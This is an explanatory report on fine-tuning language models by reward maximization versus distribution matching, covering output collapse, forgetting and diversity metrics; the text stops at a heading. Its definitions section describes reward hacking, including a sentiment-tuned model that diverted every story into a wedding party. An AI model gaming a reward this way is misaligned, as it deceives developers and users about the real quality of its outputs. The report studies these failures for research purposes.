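# Reward Maximization versus Distribution Matching in Language Models: Output Collapse and Catastrophic Forgetting

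## Language models as probability distributions, and the reward they are tuned on

Reward maximization and distribution matching are two ways to fine-tune a language model. Fine-tuning means giving a model that can already produce text a little more training, so that its outputs are more often correct, inoffensive, on topic or otherwise what its developers want. In reward maximization, the developers score each output with a number, called the reward, and train the model to make the average reward as high as possible. In distribution matching, they first specify how probable each possible output should be, then train the model to approximate those probabilities. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches under these names and works out how they are related.

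The choice matters because a model trained only to score well can end up producing very few different outputs and can lose abilities it had before. In the worst case, it produces a single nonsensical sentence that happens to score well. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind reward maximization, is now the standard way to train models on reasoning tasks. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that it makes those models much less diverse.

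### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

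π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the output's tokens in order. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.6 given the first, the answer has probability 0.3.

Sampling from a language model means drawing the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, drawing the next, and so on until the model produces an end marker. Someone who samples a thousand answers to one prompt will see many different texts, each appearing roughly in proportion to its probability. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. This report is about the collapse of that distribution.

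The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so one output can gain probability only if others lose it. The usual way of computing token probabilities never yields an exact zero, so even an absurd output has a tiny chance of appearing.

The base model, written π0, is the model before fine-tuning. The trained model, written πθ, is the model during and after fine-tuning, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers. Reinforcement-learning researchers call πθ a policy.

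As a toy example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the base model gives probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A and B are correct, like two different valid proofs of the same theorem. C is wrong, like a proof with a gap in it.

### Where the reward comes from

Rewards come from two main sources. The older one is human preference. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that accounts for their choices. In the standard formula, which Lambert derives at length, the probability that people prefer the first output is

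1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of comparisons go to the higher-scoring output. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training a language model against such a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score is a stand-in for what people want, learned from a limited set of comparisons, and Lambert treats it as a proxy at best.

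The newer source of reward is a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final answer from the response and checks whether it is 77, regardless of how the model reached it. For code, the verifier runs the model's function on known inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. For formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training, and the abbreviation RLVR is now common.

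A verifier is harder to exploit than a learned score, but it makes coarser distinctions. It gives every correct output a reward of 1, whether the output is elegant or clumsy, common or rare. In the toy example, A and B both get 1 and C gets 0.

### Expected reward and how training raises it

The quantity that reward maximization tries to increase is the expected reward, the average reward of outputs sampled from the model:

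J(θ) = Σ πθ(y) r(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and r(y) is the reward for y. For the base model in the toy example, the expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. With a 0/1 verifier, the expected reward is the probability that a sampled answer is correct.

Nobody can carry out this sum for a real model, because there are far too many possible texts. The way around the problem is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992 and which is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods. It rests on one identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability (the direction in which to move θ so that the probability rises fastest) equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into the sum gives

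∇J(θ) = average over samples y from πθ of [ r(y) ∇ log πθ(y) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. The training program samples answers, scores them, and adjusts θ slightly to raise the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward.

Tuning a model on rewards of 0 or 1 looks a lot like ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. Davis and Recht (2025) make this point in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and add that the examples come from the model being trained. Training on correct answers can therefore fail if neither the model nor its engineers can produce any. The outputs a model already favours also appear most often in its own training data.

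Estimates from small batches are noisy. The usual remedy is to weight each answer by its reward minus a baseline b, typically the average reward, instead of by the reward alone. Subtracting b doesn't change the direction of training on average. Probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the term containing b therefore averages to zero.

The toy example shows how a baseline reduces variance. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer, and obtains its probabilities by exponentiating the three scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raising the score of answer A increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.7 and lowers that of B and C at a rate of 0.3. Without a baseline, a single sampled answer yields a gradient estimate of 0.7 if it is A, −0.3 if it is B, and 0 if it is C, since C has no reward. The probability-weighted average is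 0.15. With a baseline of 0.5, the three estimates become 0.35, −0.15 and 0.15, so sampling the wrong answer C now also contributes to the update. The average is still 0.15, but the variance drops from 0.14 to 0.03.

Two descendants of REINFORCE appear throughout this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one to remove the incentive for very large updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the second large network that PPO trains to supply a baseline. Instead, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

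These differences change the goal of training less than they appear to. Davis and Recht show that, with 0/1 rewards, plain REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer, while an idealized GRPO performs it on the arcsine of that probability's square root. The second quantity rises whenever the first does, and given a flexible enough model, both reach their maximum when correct answers hold all the probability. The rescaling changes how much weight different questions get during training, but Davis and Recht say they see no reason to prefer GRPO's version. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which many training runs include to discourage drift from the base model.

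### Measuring spread and distance

Expected reward contains no information about how varied a model's outputs are. Entropy does. It is

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

with natural logarithms here and throughout. Entropy is zero when a single output holds all the probability, and it is largest when all outputs are equally likely, which for three answers gives log 3, or 1.10. The toy base model, at 1.03, is close to that ceiling.

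Comparing two distributions requires a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

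One more distribution completes the toy set-up. Delete the wrong answer C from the base model and rescale what remains so that it sums to one. The result is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. This is the filtered base model. It is always correct, and it keeps the base model's three-to-two preference for A over B. Its divergence from the base model is

0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.2) = log 2 = 0.69

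The filtered model's divergence from the base model is log 2 because the base model is right half the time, so filtering doubles the probability of every correct answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the general rule that the divergence is minus the logarithm of the fraction of the base model's outputs that are valid. For a base model that is right once in a hundred attempts, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6.

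Swapping the arguments makes the divergence infinite. KL(base || filtered) includes the term 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0), because the base model produces C half the time and the filtered model never does.

A model that always outputs A is also always correct, and its divergence from the base model is log(1 / 0.3) = 1.20.

| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Entropy | KL(model \|\| base) |
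|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Filtered base model | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

The filtered model has the smallest divergence of the three that are always correct, and this is no accident of the numbers. Dymetman proves that, of all the distributions that contain only valid outputs, the filtered model is the single closest one to the base model. The toy case shows why. For any always-correct model q, a line of algebra gives

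KL(q || base) = 0.69 + KL(q || filtered)

The first part is unavoidable for any model that drops C. The second part comes from changing the relative probabilities of A and B, and it is zero only if q is the filtered model itself. For the model that always outputs A, the second part is 0.51.

When a model πθ is trained to approximate a target distribution p, the KL divergence between them can be taken in either order. Forward KL, KL(p || πθ), is large when the model gives very little probability to outputs that are likely under p. Reverse KL, KL(πθ || p), is large when the model produces outputs that have little or no probability under p.

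### Two open questions

In the table, the filtered model and the two single-answer models all have an expected reward of exactly 1, as does every other mixture of A and B. An objective consisting only of expected reward therefore cannot rank them, even though the filtered model still produces both proofs and the single-answer models each produce only one.

Training on reward alone tends to end near the single-answer models, although it could in principle settle on any of the tied distributions, so the tie alone does not explain the collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the objective itself is the cause, and that even a perfect reward would not prevent the collapse. If they are right, the natural remedy is to specify the whole distribution and train the model toward it, which is the argument Korbak, Dymetman and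 colleagues make for distribution matching. Experiments are needed to show whether a real model trained this way keeps more of its fluency, variety and other abilities, and how much reward it gives up in exchange.

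## Collapse, forgetting and reward hacking: what each means and how it is measured

Researchers often use one term for several kinds of damage. In their comparison of reward maximization and distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" to describe a model that learns to avoid toxic text by producing a single nonsensical but nontoxic sequence. That model has four problems, each of which can occur without the others: it produces only one output, the output is gibberish, the model has lost what the base model could do, and it still earns a high reward.

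### Four definitions

Distribution collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on far fewer outputs than the intended distribution covers, even if those outputs are excellent. Much of the literature calls this mode collapse, where a mode is a peak in a distribution.

Text degeneration is a loss of fluency or coherence in the outputs. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use the word for training that raises the average reward at the expense of coherence and fluency. A reader can spot degeneration in one output but needs many samples to detect collapse. In mathematics, a "degenerate" distribution is one that puts all its probability on a single outcome, which is collapse and is unrelated to the quality of the writing.

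Catastrophic forgetting occurs when fine-tuning causes a large loss of abilities that the reward does not measure. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the base model's distribution, so it seems too broad to use the term for any loss of that distribution, as some authors do. In the toy example, a model that stops giving the wrong answer C has moved away from the base distribution without losing any useful ability.

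Reward hacking occurs when a model's output receives a high reward but its real quality is low. This can happen only when the reward differs from what the developers wanted. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, relays an example from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. His team had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, the model inserted a section break, dropped its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

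### Cases that separate the four

A model can collapse without reward hacking or forgetting. Suppose a reward ranks poems perfectly, and a model asked for a poem always writes the single best one. The model has collapsed if its users wanted more than one poem. It has not hacked the reward, because the poem really is the best. The text is also fluent, and the model may have kept all its other abilities.

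Korbak and colleagues make the general version of this argument in their paper on KL penalties as Bayesian inference. They add that better exploration would not help, because even if training sampled every possible text equally often, putting all the probability on the best text would still give the highest expected reward. They acknowledge that in translation or summarization a user may want only the best output. They argue that a full distribution is useful even then, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because methods that draw on many samples often beat the single most likely output. This is a good reason to keep some spread, but it doesn't establish how much to keep.

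Suppose the reward is 1 for any text containing the word "amazing", a reward that Khalifa and colleagues tested. A model could earn it by stringing random words together with "amazing" somewhere among them, and never write the same thing twice. This would be degeneration and reward hacking without collapse. Whether it is also forgetting depends on whether one counts fluency as an ability that the reward failed to measure. In most experiments this is only a question of labeling, because researchers usually measure fluency separately.

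Finally, a model can forget without collapsing. For example, a model fine-tuned on English questions might still give varied, fluent answers in English but no longer be able to write French. Sampling more of its English answers would not reveal this loss.

### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* mainly examines text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no one answer. It frequently assigned a probability above 99% to a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

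The post also tested whether the model was merely overconfident, which raising the sampling temperature could correct. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities before each token is drawn. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but until it did, the model kept to its stock answer. When the author rewrote part of the reply about bugs and let the model continue, it often returned to the same final sentence, in one case word for word. Yet a prompt imitating a Python interpreter produced fairly even random numbers, so the narrowness depended on the prompt.

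The original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Eleven days later the author posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A commenter on the update explained that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have had an indirect effect through those outputs. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that they came from a mix of previously trained models, but he did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models.

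The successor, text-davinci-003, was a better test because OpenAI did train it with RLHF, using PPO, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* In March 2023 another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the new model did not fixate on 97 and that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. One commenter, however, found text-davinci-003 much worse than its predecessor at writing more than one kind of poem. Both findings could be right, since a model can lack variety in poems but not in numbers. Either way, narrow outputs alone are not enough to identify the training method that produced them.

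### Entropy and perplexity

The same commenter pointed out a weakness in the follow-up post's measurement, which compared the entropy of the next token. A model whose stories all end in a wedding may still phrase each sentence in many ways, so its token entropy can look normal. Adding up entropy over the whole story wouldn't fix this, because two differently worded weddings count as different outputs. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings, lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning. The post's author had already tried that with an OpenAI model and given up, because the embeddings of similar completions were far apart.

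Entropy also rewards noise: a model that picks every token uniformly at random gets the top score and writes nothing but garbage.

Perplexity under the base model is a common check on fluency. For an output y of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) log π0(y) )

If the base model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the base model. Garbled text usually has high perplexity, but good text in a style the base model rarely produces may have it too. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, since base models are prone to repetition themselves. Perplexity also doesn't measure collapse, because a common sentence has the same low perplexity whether it appears once in the outputs or ten thousand times.

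*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes reverse perplexity, a variant that does reflect how varied the generated texts are. The evaluator trains a new language model on the generated texts and measures how well it predicts human writing. If the texts cover only a few topics or styles, the new model should predict much human writing poorly.

### Repetition within a text and across texts

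Two popular measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *ReviewAgents* (2025) defines Distinct-n as the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Khalifa and colleagues say it is usually used to measure repetition within a single output.

Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's outputs are to one another, so a high score means low variety. It adapts BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. BLEU alone can miss collapse completely, because a generator that endlessly repeats one sentence from the reference collection scores 100%, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out. *Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for comparing text generators, introduced Self-BLEU, which scores each output using the model's other outputs as the references and averages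 the results. With n-grams of up to five words, *Texygen* reported 0.408 for a model trained by ordinary next-word prediction and 0.780 for LeakGAN, a generator trained partly against a second network that learns to recognize machine-written text.

The two measures can give conflicting results, as an invented example shows. Model X produces "the red kite landed" three times. Model Y produces "rain rain rain fell", "dogs dogs dogs bark" and "ships ships ships sail".

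| Measure | Model X | Model Y | More varied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1, averaged over single texts | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | X |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 1 | 0 | Y |
| Distinct-1, all three texts pooled | 4/12 = 0.33 | 6/12 = 0.5 | Y |

Model X has collapsed and Model Y has degenerated, but a researcher who reported only the first row would miss the collapse. Naming the measure isn't enough either, because pooling the texts before counting reverses the ranking, as the last row shows. The problem arises in practice. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, one model returned the same fluent sentence in all 10,000 samples.

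Self-BLEU misses paraphrases and gives random words an excellent diversity score. It also tends to rise with the number of samples, because each extra text adds another chance of a match, so scores from different sample sizes are not comparable. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, notes that some researchers found Self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse, even though it is used for that purpose.

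### Divergence, coverage and benchmarks

KL divergence from the base model captures some of what the word counts miss. Khalifa and colleagues note that a model which puts all its probability on a few sequences will typically be far from the base model. Researchers also use KL divergence to predict forgetting. But it measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change is an improvement. In the toy example, a model that always gives the wrong answer C has a divergence of log(1/0.5) = 0.69, the same as the filtered base model, which is always right.

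For tasks with a verifier, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability c, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − c)^k. For example, if one model solves each of two problems half the time, and a second model always solves one problem and never solves the other, both have an average pass@1 of 0.5. At ten attempts, the first model reaches 0.999 and the second stays at 0.5. Pass@k can therefore reveal that a model has settled on wrong answers, but not that it has settled on a single right answer, because a model that always gives A scores 1 for every k, just as the filtered base model does.

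Measuring forgetting requires held-out benchmarks, which test abilities that the fine-tuning did not target. They detect forgetting only in abilities that someone thought to test, and accuracy can stay level while outputs become less varied. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a deployed system, studied by Pandey, whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

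Reward hacking is the hardest of the four to detect during training because the reward itself has become an unreliable measure. Bajaj observes that reward curves look normal while real usefulness declines. Detecting the decline requires a separate measure of quality, such as new human ratings, which developers usually don't collect during training.

### Too narrow, or too varied

None of these measures has a value that is correct for every task. A model's answers should be evenly spread when a user asks for a random number, but the same every time when the user asks for the capital of Peru. Even a probabilistic question may call for a fixed reply. If there is an 80% chance of rain, a useful assistant says "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of its replies and "no" in the rest. Collapse therefore has to be defined relative to an intended distribution, and a model's outputs can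 also be too varied for that distribution.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured both errors with one number. They start from the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical:

C(π) = Σ π(y)²

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A ratio of 1 means that the model repeats itself as often as the target does, a higher ratio means collapse, and a lower one means too much variety. If the target in the toy example is the filtered base model, its collision probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Always answering A gives R = 1/0.52 = 1.92. The base model is too varied, with R = 0.38/0.52 = 0.73, because it puts half its probability on a wrong answer. A model can have a ratio of 1 and still be wrong, for example if it gives C a probability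 of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4.

Training on limited data can make a model too narrow or too varied. Suppose two answers should be equally likely, but chance variation in the data leaves half of all trained models at 70/30 and the other half at 30/70. The models are correct on average, yet each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5, so random error pushes them toward collapse. A model that starts out spread over many outputs and has learned little can instead be too varied, because it gives the target's common outputs too little probability. Skobelev and colleagues saw both errors when they trained 10,000 small models from random starting points on an artificial language. The models were too varied with the least data and too narrow with most larger amounts.

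Their survey experiment used four instruction-tuned models with at most 4 billion parameters and three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Each prompt described a person's demographic group and asked one survey question with lettered options. The target was the rate at which two real respondents from that group gave the same answer. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, while the ratio for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1.

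The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real answers using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Training on only a few examples could make the ratio worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of the target for every model on every survey. The models' answers also came closer to the human ones. The median share of probability that would have to move to match the human distribution fell from 32–76% to 6–11%.

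In a second experiment, the same models wrote 32 Python programs for each contest problem, and the target was the variety among accepted human solutions. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues scored their structural similarity. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human solutions, at 0.74 and 0.84, and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied, at 1.04 and 1.64. After fine-tuning on human solutions, all four models scored between 0.92 and 1.00. The evidence for excess variety is weaker here than in the surveys, because the scores cover only outputs that parse as valid Python, and only 43% and 14% of the Qwen models' outputs did so before fine-tuning.

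The paper also proves a link between diversity and forward KL:

|C(p) − C(πθ)| ≤ √KL(p || πθ)

A model that gets close enough to its target in forward KL must therefore repeat outputs about as often as the target does. This guarantee is weak for long texts. Collision probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when the divergence over the whole output is below 1, and small differences at each token can add up to more than that over hundreds of tokens.

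The result also fits the history of text-davinci-002. Supervised fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's outputs toward that of its training examples. If the outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7 were all alike, a model that imitated them would also produce outputs with little variety.

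## Why maximizing expected reward concentrates a model on a few outputs

A model trained on reward alone could concentrate on a few outputs for two reasons. The distribution with the highest expected reward may be narrow, or training may arrive at a narrow distribution even though a broad one would have scored just as well. Korbak and colleagues argue for the first reason in their paper on KL penalties as Bayesian inference. Several papers on verifiable rewards, where many outputs tie for the top score, focus on the second.

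### The shape of the optimum

The expected reward J = Σ π(y) r(y) is linear in the probabilities. Let r* be the highest reward that any output can earn. Since the probabilities sum to one, the amount by which a model falls short of r* is

r* − J = Σ π(y) (r* − r(y))

No term in this sum is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if every output with less than the top reward has probability zero. If exactly one output earns r*, the optimal model produces that output every time.

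The derivation doesn't depend on how training finds good outputs or whether the reward is accurate, so neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would help. Korbak and colleagues add that the problem also occurs in practice, citing reports of lost fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation.

The argument shows where the maximum is, but not how strongly training pulls a model toward it. Suppose a judge scores A at 1, B at 0.99 and C at 0. The filtered base model gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4, so its expected reward is 0.996. Moving the remaining 40% from B to A would add only 0.004, while eliminating C added about 0.5. A language model can't reach the maximum anyway, because it never gives any output a probability of exactly zero.

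The argument is weaker still when outputs tie for the top reward. Korbak and colleagues note that the optimal model then puts all its probability on the tied outputs, but this doesn't determine how it divides the probability among them. With a 0/1 verifier, every correct output is tied. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every distribution over correct outputs is a global maximum, which generalizes the result of the toy example. So for verifiable rewards, the optimum explains why wrong answers disappear, but it doesn't explain the loss of correct ones.

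A forum version of the Korbak paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, illustrates collapse with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences earn the full reward, but the trained model settled on a very narrow distribution that mentioned Paris as often as possible. Extra mentions earn nothing, so something about the training process must have selected this distribution.

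### Is a single answer a problem?

Readers of the forum post also questioned whether collapse onto the best output is bad. One commenter argued that a model should often converge to zero entropy, because the best action is not random. If users want several different samples, the commenter would include that in the reward, for example by rewarding a solution on the condition that the previous attempts failed. Outputs similar to earlier ones would then be worth less, and the optimum would no longer be a single text. Another commenter replied that human feedback may never become good enough for this, in which case staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing a flawed reward.

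The paper's reply is that a spread of outputs conveys the model's uncertainty and lets methods draw on many samples. This argument holds only if the model is sometimes wrong, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that a single output would be undesirable even if it were the best.

Lochab and colleagues give a reason for spreading probability over several correct outputs that holds even with a perfect verifier. Some of those outputs may stop working after training, and nobody knows in advance which. In the toy example, if either A or B may fail, a model that always gives A could be left with no valid answer. The filtered base model keeps at least 0.4 of its probability on a valid answer, and an even split keeps 0.5. They prove that the uniform distribution over correct outputs protects best against such a loss. The proof assumes that an adversary disables the outputs whose loss does the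 most harm, so it supports spreading probability more strongly than it supports spreading it exactly evenly.

Interactive tasks, such as querying a search engine or talking with a person, raise a different difficulty. Each output affects what the model sees next, and developers may want the model to take the single best action in each situation. One commenter in the forum discussion agreed and attributed the disagreement to whether people want a language model to make decisions or to model a distribution over texts.

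Finally, developers stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. One commenter expected that, with so little optimization, developers could make any reasonable method work if it raises the reward while limiting how much the model changes. If so, the damage depends mostly on what happens before training stops.

### The path that gradient ascent takes

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path in a model simple enough to solve. As in the earlier baseline example, each possible outcome i has one adjustable score z_i, called a logit. The softmax formula gives its probability as p_i = e^(z_i) / S, where S is the sum of the exponentials for all outcomes. The logits follow the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps (gradient flow). This removes sampling noise and any difficulty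 in finding good outputs.

Raising z_i by a small amount changes log p_k at the rate 1 − p_i if k is i, and −p_i otherwise. Substituting this into the gradient of J gives

dz_i/dt = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i a_i

where a_i, the advantage, is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. The sum S cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so log(p_i / p_j) is just z_i − z_j, and

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

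The factor p_i appears because training reinforces an output only when it samples that output. If two outputs have the same positive advantage, the more common one receives more reinforcement and becomes even more likely relative to the other.

In the toy example, the average reward starts at 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5 and C has an advantage of −0.5. The logits of A, B and C change at rates of 0.15, 0.10 and −0.25. The log-odds of A over B therefore rise at a rate of 0.05, although the two answers are equally correct.

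It is possible to follow the odds all the way. The advantage of a correct answer is 1 minus the average reward, which equals p_C, the error rate. Hence dz_A/dt = p_A p_C. Since p_A is e^(z_A) / S,

d/dt e^(−z_A) = −p_C / S

The same calculation for B gives the same right-hand side, so the difference e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A) never changes. With each starting logit equal to the logarithm of its probability, it is 1/0.2 − 1/0.3 = 5/3. The sum of the three logits is also constant, because the three values of p_i a_i add up to zero. Together these two constants determine the odds ρ of A over B at every error rate:

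p_C / (1 − p_C) = (5/36) × ρ² / ((ρ − 1)³ (ρ + 1))

At ρ = 1.5 the right-hand side is 1, which matches the starting error rate of 50%. The table shows what happens as errors fall. The last column is for a different update rule, discussed later.

| Error rate | Odds of A over B, gradient flow | B's share of correct answers, gradient flow | Odds of A over B, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% | 1.5 |
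| 10% | 2.25 | 31% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 12.8 | 7% | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 38 | 2.5% | 1.5 |

The odds ρ have no upper limit. When errors are rare, ρ is about 0.37 divided by the square root of the error rate, so every hundredfold reduction in the error rate multiplies the odds by about ten. Most of the narrowing happens after the model is already right nearly all the time, when it can gain almost no more reward.

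### Is the collapse exponential and unavoidable?

Sinha and colleagues make a stronger claim than the equation supports. They say that probability ratios diverge exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimization algorithm. They reason that once p_i a_i exceeds p_j a_j, the log-ratio grows linearly, so the ratio grows exponentially. But linear growth requires the gap between the two terms to stay at least roughly constant.

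When outputs earn equal rewards, maximizing expected reward does not require the model to concentrate on a few of them. In the toy example, the gap between the logit updates for A and B is p_C × (p_A − p_B), which shrinks to zero as the error rate p_C does. Late in training, p_C falls roughly as 1/(2t), where t is training time, and the odds of A over B grow only as the square root of t, so doubling the odds requires training for four times as long.

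In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find similarly slow convergence for GRPO. In their idealized version, with a perfect verifier and learning rate η, the error rate eventually falls as 4/(η²t²). If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the error rate falls only as 1/t. They also find that the correct output with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability, as in the toy example. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies the rates for A, B and C by the same number at any moment. This changes how quickly the model moves through the table's rows, but not the odds in any row.

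Switching from ordinary gradient ascent to the natural gradient can remove the effect. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the change in the logits, while the natural gradient measures it by the change in the distribution. For a softmax model this cancels the factor p_i and leaves dz_i/dt = a_i, so the log-odds of i over j change at the rate r_i − r_j. This is the replicator equation from biology, in which each type spreads according to how its fitness compares with the average. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their original odds. In the toy example, A stays 1.5 times as likely as B while the probability of C goes to zero, so the model converges to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which is the filtered base model.

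The objective in this case is still expected reward, with no penalty or bonus. This objective ties the correct outputs, and the combination of softmax logits and ordinary gradient steps breaks the tie. Sinha and colleagues' abstract describes the log-ratio as evolving linearly in the reward difference, but that is the natural-gradient law, not the one they prove. Under the natural-gradient law, ratios diverge exponentially when rewards differ and don't diverge when rewards are equal.

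When rewards are unequal and gradients are exact, the initial values of p_i a_i do not determine which outcome wins, although the paper says they do. Suppose B has a reward of 1.1 and A has a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.52, so p_A a_A is 0.144 and p_B a_B is 0.116, and A gains on B at first. But once C has nearly disappeared, the log-odds of B over A rise at a rate of about 2 × p_A × p_B × 0.1. This rate is positive however rare B has become, so B eventually takes over. In practice, B might never overtake A, because training would have to sample B often enough to reinforce it.

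Entropy regularization adds τ times the model's entropy to the expected reward, which moves the optimum to probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ). Outputs with equal rewards are then equally likely. But the entropy bonus also rewards variety among wrong outputs. With τ = 0.2, each wrong output is about 1/148 as likely as each correct one. This is harmless if there is one wrong output, but with 3 correct outputs and 17 wrong ones the total error rate is 3.7%, and a language model can produce far more wrong texts than that.

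Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax model in such a space of 20 outputs, 3 of them correct. The entropy bonus preserved a balance among the correct outputs, and a stronger bonus shifted more probability to wrong ones. They also claim that a small enough bonus leaves wrong outputs with no probability, but under the formula wrong outputs always keep some, because e^(r/τ) is never zero. A smaller bonus can only make the error rate arbitrarily small. A KL penalty changes the optimum in a related way, starting from the base model's probabilities.

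### What random sampling adds

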